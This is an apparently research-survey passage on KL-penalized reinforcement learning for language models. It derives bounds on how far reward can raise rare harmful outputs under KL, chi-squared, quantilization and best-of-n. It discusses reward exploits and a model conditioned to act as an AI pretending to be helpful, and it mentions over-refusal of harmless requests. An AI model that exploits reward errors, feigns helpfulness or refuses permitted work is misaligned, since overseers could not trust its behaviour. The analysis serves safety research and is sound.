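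Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account leaves some observations unexplained, including the finding by Bai and colleagues (2022) that the average reward during training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula does give this relationship if rewards under the reference are normally distributed. With standard deviation σ, π* raises the average reward by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ·√(2·KL). However, this describes a series of optimal policies for different values of β, and a training run with fixed β need not pass through them.

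### Collapse without a penalty

At β = 0, the reference model no longer affects the optimal policy, which puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues add that better exploration wouldn't prevent this, since it would happen even to a policy that had tried every possible string. They cite losses of fluency or variety in tasks including translation, story generation and code generation.

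A tiny penalty and no penalty can have different effects when several outputs earn the same reward. Suppose a sentence earns a reward of 1 if it contains the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference's distribution over sentences that mention Paris, so it keeps the variety of those sentences. At exactly β = 0, every policy that always mentions Paris is equally good, including one that repeats a single sentence. Khalifa and colleagues (2021) trained a model on this reward without a penalty, and it ended up mentioning Paris as often as possible, although extra mentions earned nothing.

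Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty works because of the penalty, not the reward maximization. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning leads to degenerate text. Generative Distributional Control minimizes the divergence from a target distribution π* in the opposite direction, KL(π*‖π). This isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, but it gets comparable results. These findings are good evidence about fluency and diversity but weaker evidence about safety, because a policy can closely match a bad target and still write varied, fluent text.

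Collapse may not always be undesirable. If the reward is right, the highest-scoring answer to a factual question may be the only one anyone needs. Korbak and colleagues reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's single most probable output is often a poor one. The larger problem for safety is that, without a penalty, a single output with an overestimated score can determine the policy's behavior, however rare that output was under the reference.

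### Conditioning a predictor

Hubinger and colleagues value closeness because the reference is a base model, which predicts text. When conditioned on an observation, it predicts the text that would go with that observation. They think such a predictor could be as safe as a model that imitates trusted humans, and more capable, because it could also predict what people absent from its training data would write. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that reinforcement learning from human feedback produces such a predictor, conditioned on something, rather than an agent with aims of its own. They argue that if the Bayesian result held in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true.

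If the reward is minus infinity for every unacceptable output and zero for the rest, as in the curse-word example, the optimal policy is exactly the reference conditioned on the output being acceptable. If the reward is 1 whenever a cat is in the camera frame and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy for small β is close to the reference conditioned on a cat being in the frame.

Reweighting by a graded reward can favor an exploit far more than conditioning does. In the earlier four-output example, conditioning on a reward of at least 1 keeps both the good answer and the exploit, so the exploit makes up about 0.01% of the outputs. Reweighting by the reward at β = 0.2 raised that to 71%, because the exploit's score of 3 gave it much more weight than the good answer's score of 1. Hubinger and colleagues recommend rewards based on the logarithm of a probability judgment, so that it's clear what the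 policy is conditioned on, or at least bounded rewards, which limit the size of the update. A bound only helps if it is low enough. In this example, a cap of 1 would remove the exploit's advantage, but a cap of 3 would leave it in place.

Even a correct update may not determine which predictor results. Hubinger and colleagues note that a reward for helpfulness could condition the model on "This is a very helpful AI" or on "This is an AI pretending to be helpful", since both are consistent with good performance on the reward. Similarly, a reward for beautiful images could lead the model to predict a more beautiful world, or a flatterer who wants the rater's approval.

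The odds rule shows why more reward may not resolve this. Suppose the reference is a mixture of possible authors, in which a sincere helper is 100 times as common as a pretender. If both always write acceptable answers, the odds between them stay at 100 to 1. If the pretender is slightly better at pleasing raters, the odds shift toward it. For example, if each transcript contains 50 tasks by one author, and the helper passes each task 90% of the time and the pretender 99%, then the pretender is slightly more common than the helper among transcripts that pass all 50. The two may act alike on every training prompt and differently elsewhere, where the objective doesn't constrain the policy. A real network need not contain anything like a list of authors, but the example shows that exact conditioning can select the wrong author.

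The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Hubinger and colleagues point out that models trained by reinforcement learning often lose variety, as when a model trained to avoid harm also refuses harmless requests. They take this as a sign that trained models depart from the Bayesian optimum, possibly in more dangerous ways too. But the optimum itself can be narrow when β is small, as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues, so a loss of variety doesn't prove a departure from it.

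They also suggest that some loss of variety could improve safety. Pretraining strongly penalizes a model for giving low probability to things people write, but only weakly penalizes it for giving probability to things nobody would write. A base model therefore sometimes produces text that no human would. Training on human approval counteracts this by favoring outputs that people would accept.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss another option, the decision transformer, which predicts the reward of an output before writing it. Designers can then condition on a chosen level of reward instead of pushing for as much as possible. Choosing a score that the reference reaches fairly often would avoid extreme outputs, but if designers asked for a score far above any in the training data, the result could be more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning.

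### A practical device or a goal in itself?

When Korbak and colleagues presented their argument online, alignment researchers disagreed about how much closeness to the reference matters. One side accepted the mathematics but saw the penalty as a practical device that keeps the policy exploring and slows its change enough for the reward model, and perhaps a human overseer, to keep up. On this view, designers should work out what they care about and optimize for that. If they want ten different answers, they should reward variety, since web text is not an especially good guide to how varied the answers should be. Another participant expected that, at the modest levels of optimization then in use, most methods of limiting how far the policy moves would work about equally well.

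The other side thought it very important that the trained policy be a real conditional of the original policy. Human feedback may never be good enough for a goal such as telling the truth on hard questions, and in that case staying close to existing data is one of the few protections against a policy that exploits errors in the feedback. A defender of the Bayesian reading added that web text already contains much of human knowledge and values, so training only has to adjust what the model learned from it, and the reward model only has to be accurate on similar text.

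The choice between these positions depends largely on how good the feedback is. In the two-output example with β = 0.5, the optimal policy produced the higher-scoring output B only 45% of the time. The penalty therefore gives up more than half of the possible gain if B is better, but prevents more than half of the damage if B's score is a mistake. The choice also depends on the intended use. For a system that answers questions from human knowledge, it is reasonable to preserve the distribution of human text. For an agent that has to find the shortest route through a maze, preserving a spread of plausible human routes has little value of its own.

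### Exact zeros and small divergences

The Goodhart argument holds if the divergence is small, the reward model is accurate on typical outputs of the reference, and its errors elsewhere aren't so large that rare outputs dominate. No output has to have zero probability. When the reward model is regularly retrained, the divergence only has to stay small between retrainings.

The Bayesian reading holds however far the policy diverges from the reference. An update that makes a flattering answer almost certain is still a correct Bayesian update, so the reading alone can't show that a policy is safe. Safety depends on how probable bad outputs were under the prior and how strongly the reward favors them.

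The conditioning argument is strongest when the predictor gives all deceptive text exactly zero probability, because conditioning can't introduce anything the predictor would never write, whatever the reward. If the predictor gives deceptive text a small positive probability, a demanding enough condition can select mostly that text. The argument then requires both a low starting probability for whatever the designers want to avoid and small updates. Training the reference to imitate trusted people doesn't necessarily provide this, since *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* argues that a KL constraint to a Bayesian imitator can't reliably control an advanced agent.

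## Does a language model give any output zero probability?

The network inside a language model gives every token a probability above zero. Exact zeros come from rounding or from rules that developers add on top of the network. Most of these zeros affect only how the model samples text and don't change the reference model in the KL penalty.

### Why a softmax never gives zero

At each position, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If token a has score z_a, its probability is

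p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token gets a probability above zero. Training can lower a token's score, but only a score of minus infinity would remove the token, and no finite number of finite updates can get there.

If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most Δ and the vocabulary has V tokens, every token has a probability of at least e^(−Δ)/V. For GPT-2, which has 50,257 tokens, Δ = 30 gives a minimum of about 2 in 10^18, or a surprisal of 40.8 nats.

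The probability of a whole string is a product of these positive numbers, so it is positive too. In the same example, a string of 100 tokens (counting the one that ends it) has a probability of at least 10^−1773. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, point out that a finite vocabulary and a limit on length leave only finitely many possible outputs. The least probable of these still has a probability above zero. A policy's KL divergence from such a reference is at most the surprisal of that output, so the divergence is always finite and the support result rules nothing out.

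### Masked tokens

A developer can give a token zero probability by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. Software that forces a model to write valid JSON, a structured data format, does this at every step to each token that would break the format.

Such masks normally apply only during sampling. The reference in the KL penalty only assigns probabilities to text that the policy has already generated, so a mask affects it only if the training code applies the mask there as well. Masking only the policy leaves the divergence finite, but masking only the reference makes it infinite for any policy that can generate a masked token.

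Masking a token also doesn't necessarily ban a word, because most tokenizers can build the same word from several combinations of smaller tokens. To guarantee that a dialogue system never produces a curse word, as in the earlier example, developers would have to check the text itself.

### Top-k and top-p truncation

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable next tokens and gives the rest probability zero. Top-p sampling does the same with the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. With p = 0.97, the sampler keeps the first three, which total 98%. It rescales them to 61.2%, 30.6% and 8.2%, and gives the fourth token probability zero.

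Truncation causes a problem in reinforcement learning because training compares each token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that sampled it. If only the sampler truncates, these probabilities differ even when the two policies have identical weights. In this example, the first token has probability 61.2% in the sampler and 60% in the trainer.

DeepSeek (2025) describes a fix called Keep Sampling Mask in its report on DeepSeek-V3.2. The training code saves the top-p or top-k mask from sampling and applies it to the policy during the update. DeepSeek wanted to keep truncation because it prevents very unlikely tokens from becoming training targets. It also found that top-p sampling with the saved mask helped the model keep to one language. Microsoft AI (2026) used the same method for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, with p = 0.97. Without the mask,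 training could diverge within a few steps.

Developers can also avoid the mismatch by not truncating. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports experiments with top-p set to 1 and no top-k limit, so the sampler could produce any token in the vocabulary. Training with a truncated policy is older than these recipes. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes an algorithm that takes its top-p mask from a copy of the policy and updates the copy only at fixed intervals.

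These zeros are real, but they don't provide the protection of the support result, for two reasons. The first is that the mask comes from the policy, which changes during training, whereas a zero in a fixed reference would be permanent. All contexts share the same weights, so updates on other text can change the score of a token that the sampler never picks. If the four probabilities drift to 58%, 29%, 9% and 4%, the first three total only 96%, and the fourth token becomes possible again.

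Also, the reference usually has no mask. DeepSeek's objective includes a KL penalty, but the report describes the mask only for the sampling policy and the policy in training. According to the report, a weak penalty, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics. Microsoft AI's objective has no penalty for divergence from a reference, so the policy isn't limited to any reference's support.

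Leaving the reference unmasked adds little to the penalty. If a policy matches the reference except for top-p truncation at 0.97, the tokens it keeps at each step hold at least 97% of the reference's probability. Its KL divergence from the reference is therefore at most −ln 0.97, or about 0.03 nats, per token, and at most about 30 nats over 1,000 tokens.

Developers could truncate the reference too, which would create permanent zeros. If the reference refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time and the first token settles whether it refuses, top-p truncation at 0.97 would usually remove every opening that leads to compliance. But truncation looks at one token at a time, so it doesn't reliably remove the least probable outputs. Truncation at 0.97 never removes a string of 20 tokens that each have probability 5%, although the string's total probability is about one in 10^26. It can remove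 a string with a total probability of 1% if one of the tokens is in the excluded 3%. A harmful answer could therefore remain possible if it departs from a refusal through tokens that are each only mildly unusual.

### Length limits

A sampler with a cap of 8,000 tokens can never produce a complete answer of 20,000. Like truncation, the cap restricts sampling, and the reference can still score text of any length that fits in its context window. The cap can also change during training. Microsoft AI started with a cap of 8,000 tokens and doubled it in stages to 128,000, so long answers that were impossible early in training became possible later.

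Some training code also skips any rollout that reaches the cap. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, explains that a model shouldn't learn from an unfinished answer or be punished for it. In the run it describes, many good answers were long enough to hit the cap, so skipping them discarded most of the batch and learning stalled. Neither the reward nor a KL penalty acts on skipped rollouts, so the policy can still write long outputs, but training does nothing to keep them close to the reference.

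### Rounding to zero

Computers store numbers with a limited range. In 16-bit half precision, a probability below about 3 in 100 million rounds to zero. In 32-bit precision, the threshold is around 10^−45. If the sampler rounds a token's probability to zero, it can't pick that token.

Rounding rarely makes the reference model's probability zero in the penalty, because the penalty needs only the logarithm of that probability. Training code normally computes this logarithm directly from the scores as z_a − ln Σ exp(z_b), so a probability too small to store can still have an ordinary logarithm, such as −200.

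Numerical error makes small probabilities less certain in relative terms. Many training systems sample text with one program and compute updates with another, and the two give the same token slightly different probabilities. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Killian (2026) found that the discrepancy behaves like a shift in the token's log-odds, with roughly the same distribution for likely and unlikely tokens. A shift of 0.1 moves a probability of 99.9% by only 0.01 percentage points, but it raises a probability of one in a million by about 10% of its value.

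*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) proposes removing the least probable tokens for this reason. In both the sampling and training programs, it gives probability zero to any token less than about 1/440,000 as likely as the most probable one. A very wide range of behavior remains possible. If the most common opening is a refusal, an opening that leads to a harmful answer once in 1,000 replies is far above the threshold.

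### Surprisal as a price

If the reference gives every output a positive probability, a policy can produce any output with a finite divergence from the reference. A policy that always produces output y has a divergence of −ln π_ref(y) nats, which is the surprisal of y. Making y ten times rarer under the reference adds 2.3 nats.

Aminian and colleagues use a related measure, called coverage, for how well the reference covers the outputs that an optimal policy favors. Coverage is the sum of π*(y)²/π_ref(y) over all outputs. For a policy that always writes y, the sum is 1/π_ref(y), and its logarithm is the surprisal of y.

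An experiment in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how small a string's probability can be under a language model. Kwa and colleagues tested whether the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gives extremely high scores to any strings. Random sampling is unlikely to find such strings, so they used a search method that repeatedly changes tokens to raise the score. The highest-scoring string it found had 133 tokens, a reward of about 2.24, and a log-probability of −1,339.70 under Llama-2-chat, a dialogue model from Meta.

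A policy that always produced this string would therefore have a KL divergence of about 1,340 nats from the reference model. The string's probability under the reference model is around 10^−582, which is too small to store as a 64-bit floating-point number, but its logarithm is easy to store. The divergence averages 10.1 nats per token, as if each token had a probability of one in 24,000. If the reference model chose evenly among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, the average would be 10.4 nats.

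There are about 10^599 strings of 133 tokens in this vocabulary. At most 10^582 of them can be at least as probable as the one the search found, because probabilities can't add up to more than 1. So well over 99.999% of strings of that length are even less probable.

A policy doesn't have to produce an output every time. Suppose it produces y with probability α and otherwise follows the reference's distribution over the other outputs. If q is the reference's probability for y, the divergence is

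α·ln(α/q) + (1 − α)·ln[(1 − α)/(1 − q)]

For a very rare output, this is roughly α times the full price.

| Probability of the output under the reference | Always (nats) | 10% of the time (nats) | 1% of the time (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 1.75 | 0.15 |
| The 133-token string | 1,340 | 134 | 13.3 |

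Kwa and colleagues estimate that a policy producing their string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama-2-chat, using an approximation that drops the small second term. Producing the string that often would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, far less than the 1.3-point penalty at β = 0.1. With the same divergence, a policy could write only the best one in 630,000 of Llama-2-chat's ordinary outputs, and the researchers note that selecting outputs by reward in this way gives much more reward. Producing a rare string is worthwhile only if its reward is extremely high, which is the case their theorems address.

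The table is less reassuring about outputs that are merely uncommon. Raising a one-in-a-million output to 1% of replies multiplies its frequency by 10,000 but requires a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, far below the 10-nat target in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment task. If a harmful action does serious damage even at one in a hundred replies, a small total divergence gives little assurance that the policy avoids it.

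### One string and a class of strings

The figure of 1,340 nats applies to one exact sequence of tokens, but harmful behavior usually isn't tied to one. Dangerous instructions can be reordered, reworded or translated and still be just as dangerous. The probability of the behavior is the sum of the probabilities of all these versions.

Suppose a harmful answer has 200 tokens and each exact wording has a surprisal of 300 nats, or 1.5 nats per token. If there are about 4.3 equally suitable choices for each token, there are roughly e^290 wordings. Their total probability is e^290 × e^−300 = e^−10, or about one in 22,000. A policy that always gives some version of the answer therefore needs a KL divergence of at least 10 nats from the reference model, while one that always gives the same wording needs 300.

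The same calculation works for any class of outputs C. If a policy writes only outputs in C, its divergence splits into two parts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = −ln π_ref(C) + KL(π‖π_ref(·|C))

The first part is the KL divergence that comes from always producing an output in C. The second measures how much the policy's distribution over the outputs in C differs from the reference's distribution over those same outputs. It is zero when the policy varies its wording exactly as the reference would, and in the example it is 290 nats when the policy always uses a single wording. For the earlier policy that never refused a dangerous request, the second part was zero, so the total was the 6.9 nats from the first.

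Producing any output from a class requires less KL divergence than producing one particular output, and the size of the difference depends on how many versions would serve the same purpose. Suppose a policy has to output one particular password of 20 random letters and digits that appears nowhere in its prompt or training data. If the reference model assigns equal probability to all 62 possible characters at each position, outputting the password requires a KL divergence of about 83 nats, however the surrounding sentence is phrased. For persuasion, flattery or bad advice, almost any wording will do, so the divergence required for one example can greatly overestimate the divergence required for the behavior.

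This matters when developers use log-probabilities to test a reference model. If a harmful answer they write has a surprisal of 300 nats, the behavior requires a KL divergence of at most 300 nats from the reference model, but it could require as little as 10.

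## How far can reward raise the probability of a rare output?

Some class of bad outputs has total probability p under the reference model and q under the trained policy. If p is positive, training can raise q above it, and how far depends mostly on how training restricts the policy. For example, when p is one in a billion, the optimal policy for rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1 has q of at most about one in 45,000. For the same p, q can reach 52% with a KL budget of 10 nats, while picking the best of 100 samples from the reference keeps q at or below one in ten million. All three figures are worst cases over possible rewards, so they hold even if the reward model scores the bad outputs above everything else. The value of p here is only an example, and its actual value for harmful outputs has to be measured.

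### A fixed β and a bounded reward

The formula for the optimal policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Suppose all rewards for a prompt lie between r_min and r_max, and let R be the difference. The exponential is then at most exp(r_max/β). Z is the average of these exponentials over the reference's outputs, so it is at least exp(r_min/β). The factor is therefore at most

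exp(r_max/β) / exp(r_min/β) = exp(R/β)

Summing over the outputs in the class gives q ≤ p·exp(R/β). *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves the bound and also shows that reward can't lower an output's probability by more than a factor of exp(R/β).

For a checker that gives 0 or 1, R is 1. At β = 0.1 the factor is at most e^10, or about 22,000, which turns one in a billion into 2.2 × 10^−5. In the exact worst case, the odds p/(1 − p) are multiplied by exp(R/β), which gives these values of q:

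| R/β | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.00027% | 0.00000027% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.015% | 0.000015% |
| 10 | 96% | 2.2% | 0.0022% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 99.8% | 33% |

The protection disappears as R/β approaches ln(1/p), the surprisal of the class, which is 20.7 when p is one in a billion. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 squares the factor and raises the probability in the last column from 0.0022% to 33%.

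In the worst case, the reward is r_max for every bad output and r_min for every other output. A reward of the same form is also the best one for correcting an unwanted habit of the reference. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, among rewards limited to the range from 0 to B, the KL-penalized objective yields the most true utility when the reward is B for every output whose utility is above a threshold and 0 for every output below it. In the paper's example, a reference answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the neutral reply at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. At β = 1, using these values as rewards raises the neutral reply's probability only to 23%, while rewards of 3 and 0 raise it to 69%. The same theorem gives the worst-case reward if we define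 "utility" as 1 for bad outputs and 0 for the rest.

In practice the bound is often loose, because Z is usually well above its minimum. By Jensen's inequality, Z is at least exp(r̄/β), where r̄ is the reference model's average reward, so an output with the top reward becomes at most exp((r_max − r̄)/β) times as likely. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the reference model averages 0.8, this factor is at most e^2, or about 7.4, at β = 0.1, rather than 22,000.

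A 0-or-1 checker gives an even simpler limit: if the reference passes the checker with probability s, no output's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/s, however small β is. A cheat that passes the checker can at most double in probability on a problem the reference solves half the time, but at β = 0.1 it can become about 6,900 times as common on a problem the reference solves once in 10,000 attempts. A rare cheat therefore gains the most on hard prompts, where almost nothing else earns reward.

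### When the ratio bound fails

The bound requires a known R. A learned reward model can give scores of any size unless the designers clip them to a fixed interval, and a single extreme score can make R much larger than the range of scores on ordinary outputs.

The bound also applies only to the optimal policy. Huang and colleagues use it to discard candidate policies before learning starts, since a policy that violates it anywhere can't be optimal. Imperfect training can still produce such a policy.

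Repeated rounds of training also weaken the bound relative to the original reference model, although the bound still holds within each round. If each round uses the previous round's optimal policy as its reference and keeps the same reward and β, the exponential factors multiply, so two rounds at β = 0.1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.05. If a bad class starts with a probability of one in a billion and gets the maximum reward while all other outputs get the minimum, q is 0.0022% after one round at β = 0.1, 33% after two and 99.99% after three.

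A similar bound holds for decoding methods that apply the reward at every token instead of to the finished output. Wang and colleagues study two such methods for steering a fixed model and prove that the KL divergence from the base model is at most T·B/β, where T is the maximum length in tokens. The extra factor of T arises because these methods reweight each step by approximate values, which may not cancel along the output as exact soft values do.

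Suppose a bad output has three tokens, each with probability one in 1,000 under the reference, and B/β = 10. Exact optimization can raise the output's probability from one in a billion to 0.0022%. If a method instead scores unfinished text as if it were complete, and the reward model gives B to each stage of the bad output and 0 to every alternative, the probability of each token rises to about 96%, and that of the complete output to 88%.

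### The bound under a KL budget

A KL budget of D nats doesn't limit the change in any single output's probability. To find the highest q it allows, sort all outputs into the bad class C and everything else. Within C, each output's probability is the probability of C times the output's probability given C, and the same holds outside C. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence splits into three terms:

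KL(π‖π_ref) = [q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))] + q·KL_C + (1 − q)·KL_rest

KL_C is the divergence between the two models' distributions over bad outputs, given that the output is bad, and KL_rest is the same for the other outputs. Neither can be negative. Dropping them leaves

q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D

The left side is the KL divergence between two coins that land on "bad" with probabilities q and p. It rises with q when q is above p, so each value of D gives one maximum q. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) uses the same grouping to study how far a policy can raise the probability of a rare action.

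| KL budget (nats) | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 80% | 41% | 27% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 52% |
| *Budget at which q reaches 100%* | *6.9* | *13.8* | *20.7* |

Bad outputs are a million times rarer under the reference in the last column than in the first. With a budget of 1 nat, this lowers the maximum q by less than a factor of four.

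To see why, note that the two-coin divergence is at least q·ln(1/p) − ln 2, which gives a simple bound:

q ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

Making a bad class rarer under the reference model helps very slowly, because the bound on q depends on p only through its logarithm. To guarantee that q stays below 1% under a KL budget of 10 nats, p would have to be below about 10^−437. A single long string can be that improbable, but a whole class of harmful behavior might not be.

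The designers can instead shrink the budget. If p is one in a billion, keeping q below one in a million requires a budget of about 0.000006 nats, which leaves training almost no room to change anything. A KL budget alone is therefore a poor way to guarantee that an event happens less than once in a million replies.

### The worst case is an ordinary optimum

One might hope that only a strange policy could reach these limits. But the inequality becomes an equality exactly when KL_C and KL_rest are both zero, which means the policy keeps the reference's proportions among the bad outputs and also among the others. It just raises every bad output by the factor q/p and lowers the rest by (1 − q)/(1 − p). That is the reweighted reference for a reward that gives all bad outputs the same bonus and everything else zero. By the odds rule, the bonus has to be

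β · ln[ q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) ]

At β = 0.1 and p = one in a billion, a bonus of 1.57 gives a q of 0.68% and a divergence of 0.1 nats. A bonus of 1.80 gives 5.9% and 1 nat, and a bonus of 2.08 gives 52% and 10 nats. Overestimating the bonus by about half a point is enough to move from the first policy to the last. Under a KL cap, any positive bonus makes the worst-case policy optimal, because the reward favors no other change from the reference model.

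In real training, useful changes also use up part of the divergence budget. Suppose the policy's ordinary outputs have already moved 9 nats away from the reference's ordinary outputs, and the total cap is 10. The split above then allows a q of about 12%, compared with 52% when the whole budget is free. A 1-nat budget alone would allow only 5.9%. The limit is higher here because each bad output replaces a useful one and frees the divergence that the useful one contributed.

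The KL budget and the ratio bound can give very different guarantees for the same number of nats. If no output's probability rises by more than a factor of e^10, the KL divergence is at most 10 nats, because the average log-ratio can't exceed the largest one. The ratio bound then limits a one-in-a-billion class to a probability of 0.0022%, while the KL divergence alone limits q to 52%. A developer who reports only a trained model's divergence omits its largest log-ratios, which matter most for rare outputs.

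### Chi-squared divergence and the direction of the KL

Chi-squared divergence penalizes large ratios much more heavily than KL does:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1

The sum is the quantity that Aminian and colleagues call coverage. Sorting outputs into two classes works here too, and it gives

(q − p)² / (p(1 − p)) ≤ D, so q ≤ p + √(D·p(1 − p))

If the reference model gives an output probability p of one in a billion, a policy with a chi-squared divergence budget of 1 can give it a probability of at most about 3.2 × 10^−5. Russo proves that, for a fixed budget, the highest probability a policy can give a rare output shrinks like √p under chi-squared divergence and more slowly, like 1/ln(1/p), under KL.

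The difference comes from how each divergence weights a rare output. Raising the probability of a class of outputs from p to a much larger q adds roughly q·ln(q/p) to the KL divergence and q²/p to the chi-squared divergence. If p is 100 times smaller and q stays the same, the KL term increases by only about 4.6q, while the chi-squared term becomes 100 times larger.

To compare the two fairly, the budgets should allow about the same amount of useful change. Take a policy that writes only the better half of the reference's outputs, in the reference's proportions. Its KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, its chi-squared divergence is 1, and no output becomes more than twice as likely. If we set each limit so that it just permits this policy, the highest values of q are:

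| Limit | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref) at most 0.69 nats | 1 in 6 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 24 |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 1 | 1 in 31 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Probability ratio at most 2 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500 million |

All three limits allow the same improvement on ordinary outputs, but they give very different protection against rare ones. This is one reason some researchers train with chi-squared penalties.

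The KL divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref‖π), gives no useful bound on q. It barely penalizes adding outputs that the reference almost never writes, as in the earlier four-output example. For small p, the highest possible q is about 1 − e^(−D). With a budget of 1 nat, that is about 63% whether p is one in a million or one in a billion. Russo notes that TRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, limits the divergence in this direction, which keeps the new policy from dropping actions that the old one took.

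The names of the two directions often cause confusion. Russo calls KL(π‖π_ref) the "forward" KL, but many papers on language models and on approximate Bayesian inference call it "reverse". Only one direction heavily penalizes rare outputs, so checking the formula is safer than relying on the name.

### Quantilization

A cap on the probability ratio gives the strongest of these guarantees, and AI safety researchers discussed the idea well before KL-penalized language models were common. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarizes a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. She wanted an alternative to agents that maximize expected utility, because a maximizer told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash if nobody had thought to count crashes as a loss.

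Her alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a distribution over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction f of the distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top 10%, so each action it keeps becomes ten times as likely and the probability of every other action drops to zero.

No action's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/f, so the expected value of any non-negative cost rises by at most the same factor. A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the original distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. This holds even if nobody knows what the cost is. If the cost is 1 for a bad output and 0 otherwise, the bound becomes q ≤ p/f.

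MIRI adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this guarantee. A guarantee that covers every possible cost has to cover a cost that falls on one action alone, so it amounts to a cap on each action's ratio. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility under that cap by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows, until the probability runs out.

The guarantee depends on how rare failures are in the starting distribution. The forum post *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust a human starting distribution. A teacher may leave some failures out of a reward function, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The missing failures would then mostly be rare in the teacher's own behavior, and a modest ratio cap would keep them rare. If those failures are catastrophic, a hundredfold increase in their probability may still be too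 much.

Quantilization also addresses the objection that an agent aiming for "good enough" might build a maximizer and hand it the task, since that is an effective way to get a good result. A quantilizer can do this too, but the probability that it does is limited by the probability of that action under the starting distribution.

MIRI reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. When a quantilizer makes each choice separately, the cap applies to each one, so the increases in probability can multiply. Suppose a disaster requires nine bad choices in a row, each with probability 10% under the starting distribution, so that the whole sequence has probability one in a billion. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks whole sequences and chooses once can raise that at most tenfold, to one in 100 million. If it instead ranks actions separately at each step, and its utility function always prefers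 the bad choice, it will produce the disaster with certainty.

### Best-of-n sampling

Language-model developers already use a method with the same kind of cap. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n outputs from the reference, score them and keep the one with the highest score. A bad output can win only if it is among the n samples. The chance that at least one sample is bad is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most n·p, so

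q ≤ n·p

The bound assumes only that the samples come from the reference model, so it holds for any reward, including an unbounded one. Even an output with a wildly inflated score has to appear among the samples before it can be chosen.

The KL divergence of best-of-n understates this protection. Aminian and colleagues cite an upper bound of ln n − 1 + 1/n, which is about 3.6 nats for n = 100. A policy with a KL divergence of 3.6 nats could raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion class of outputs to 20%, but best-of-100 can't raise it above one in ten million. Even at n = 60,000, where the KL bound is about 10 nats, the probability stays at or below 0.006%. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling can therefore have the same measured divergence but very different worst cases.

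Aminian and colleagues analyze a softer version, which chooses among the n samples at random with weights exp(r/β). This multiplies an output's probability by the average ratio of its weight to the mean weight of the n samples, one of which is the output itself. The mean is at least 1/n of that output's weight, so the factor is at most n. The mean is also at least exp(r_min/β), so with bounded rewards the factor is also at most exp(R/β), and the smaller cap applies.

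Training a model on the chosen outputs can preserve the cap if the model learns their distribution exactly. But if developers sample from the new model and repeat the process, the caps multiply, so three rounds of best-of-1,000 can raise an output's probability by a factor of up to a billion.

### The same limit on useful outputs

These bounds apply equally to good and bad classes of output. If the reference finds a correct proof once in a billion attempts, best-of-100 finds it at most once in ten million, and a quantilizer is similarly limited. A policy with a KL divergence of 20.7 nats from the reference could produce the proof every time. Training that brings out very rare abilities requires large probability ratios on some outputs, and a cap that applies equally to all outputs can't allow those ratios for proofs while forbidding them for exploits.

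Russo analyzes a common method that limits how much an output's probability can rise. Developers collect attempts, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. In language generation, this multiplies the probability of each successful output by 1/s, where s is the reference's success rate, and removes the failures. Russo proves that the method maximizes a first-order estimate of the improvement in success rate, subject to a limit on chi-squared divergence that the data automatically determine.

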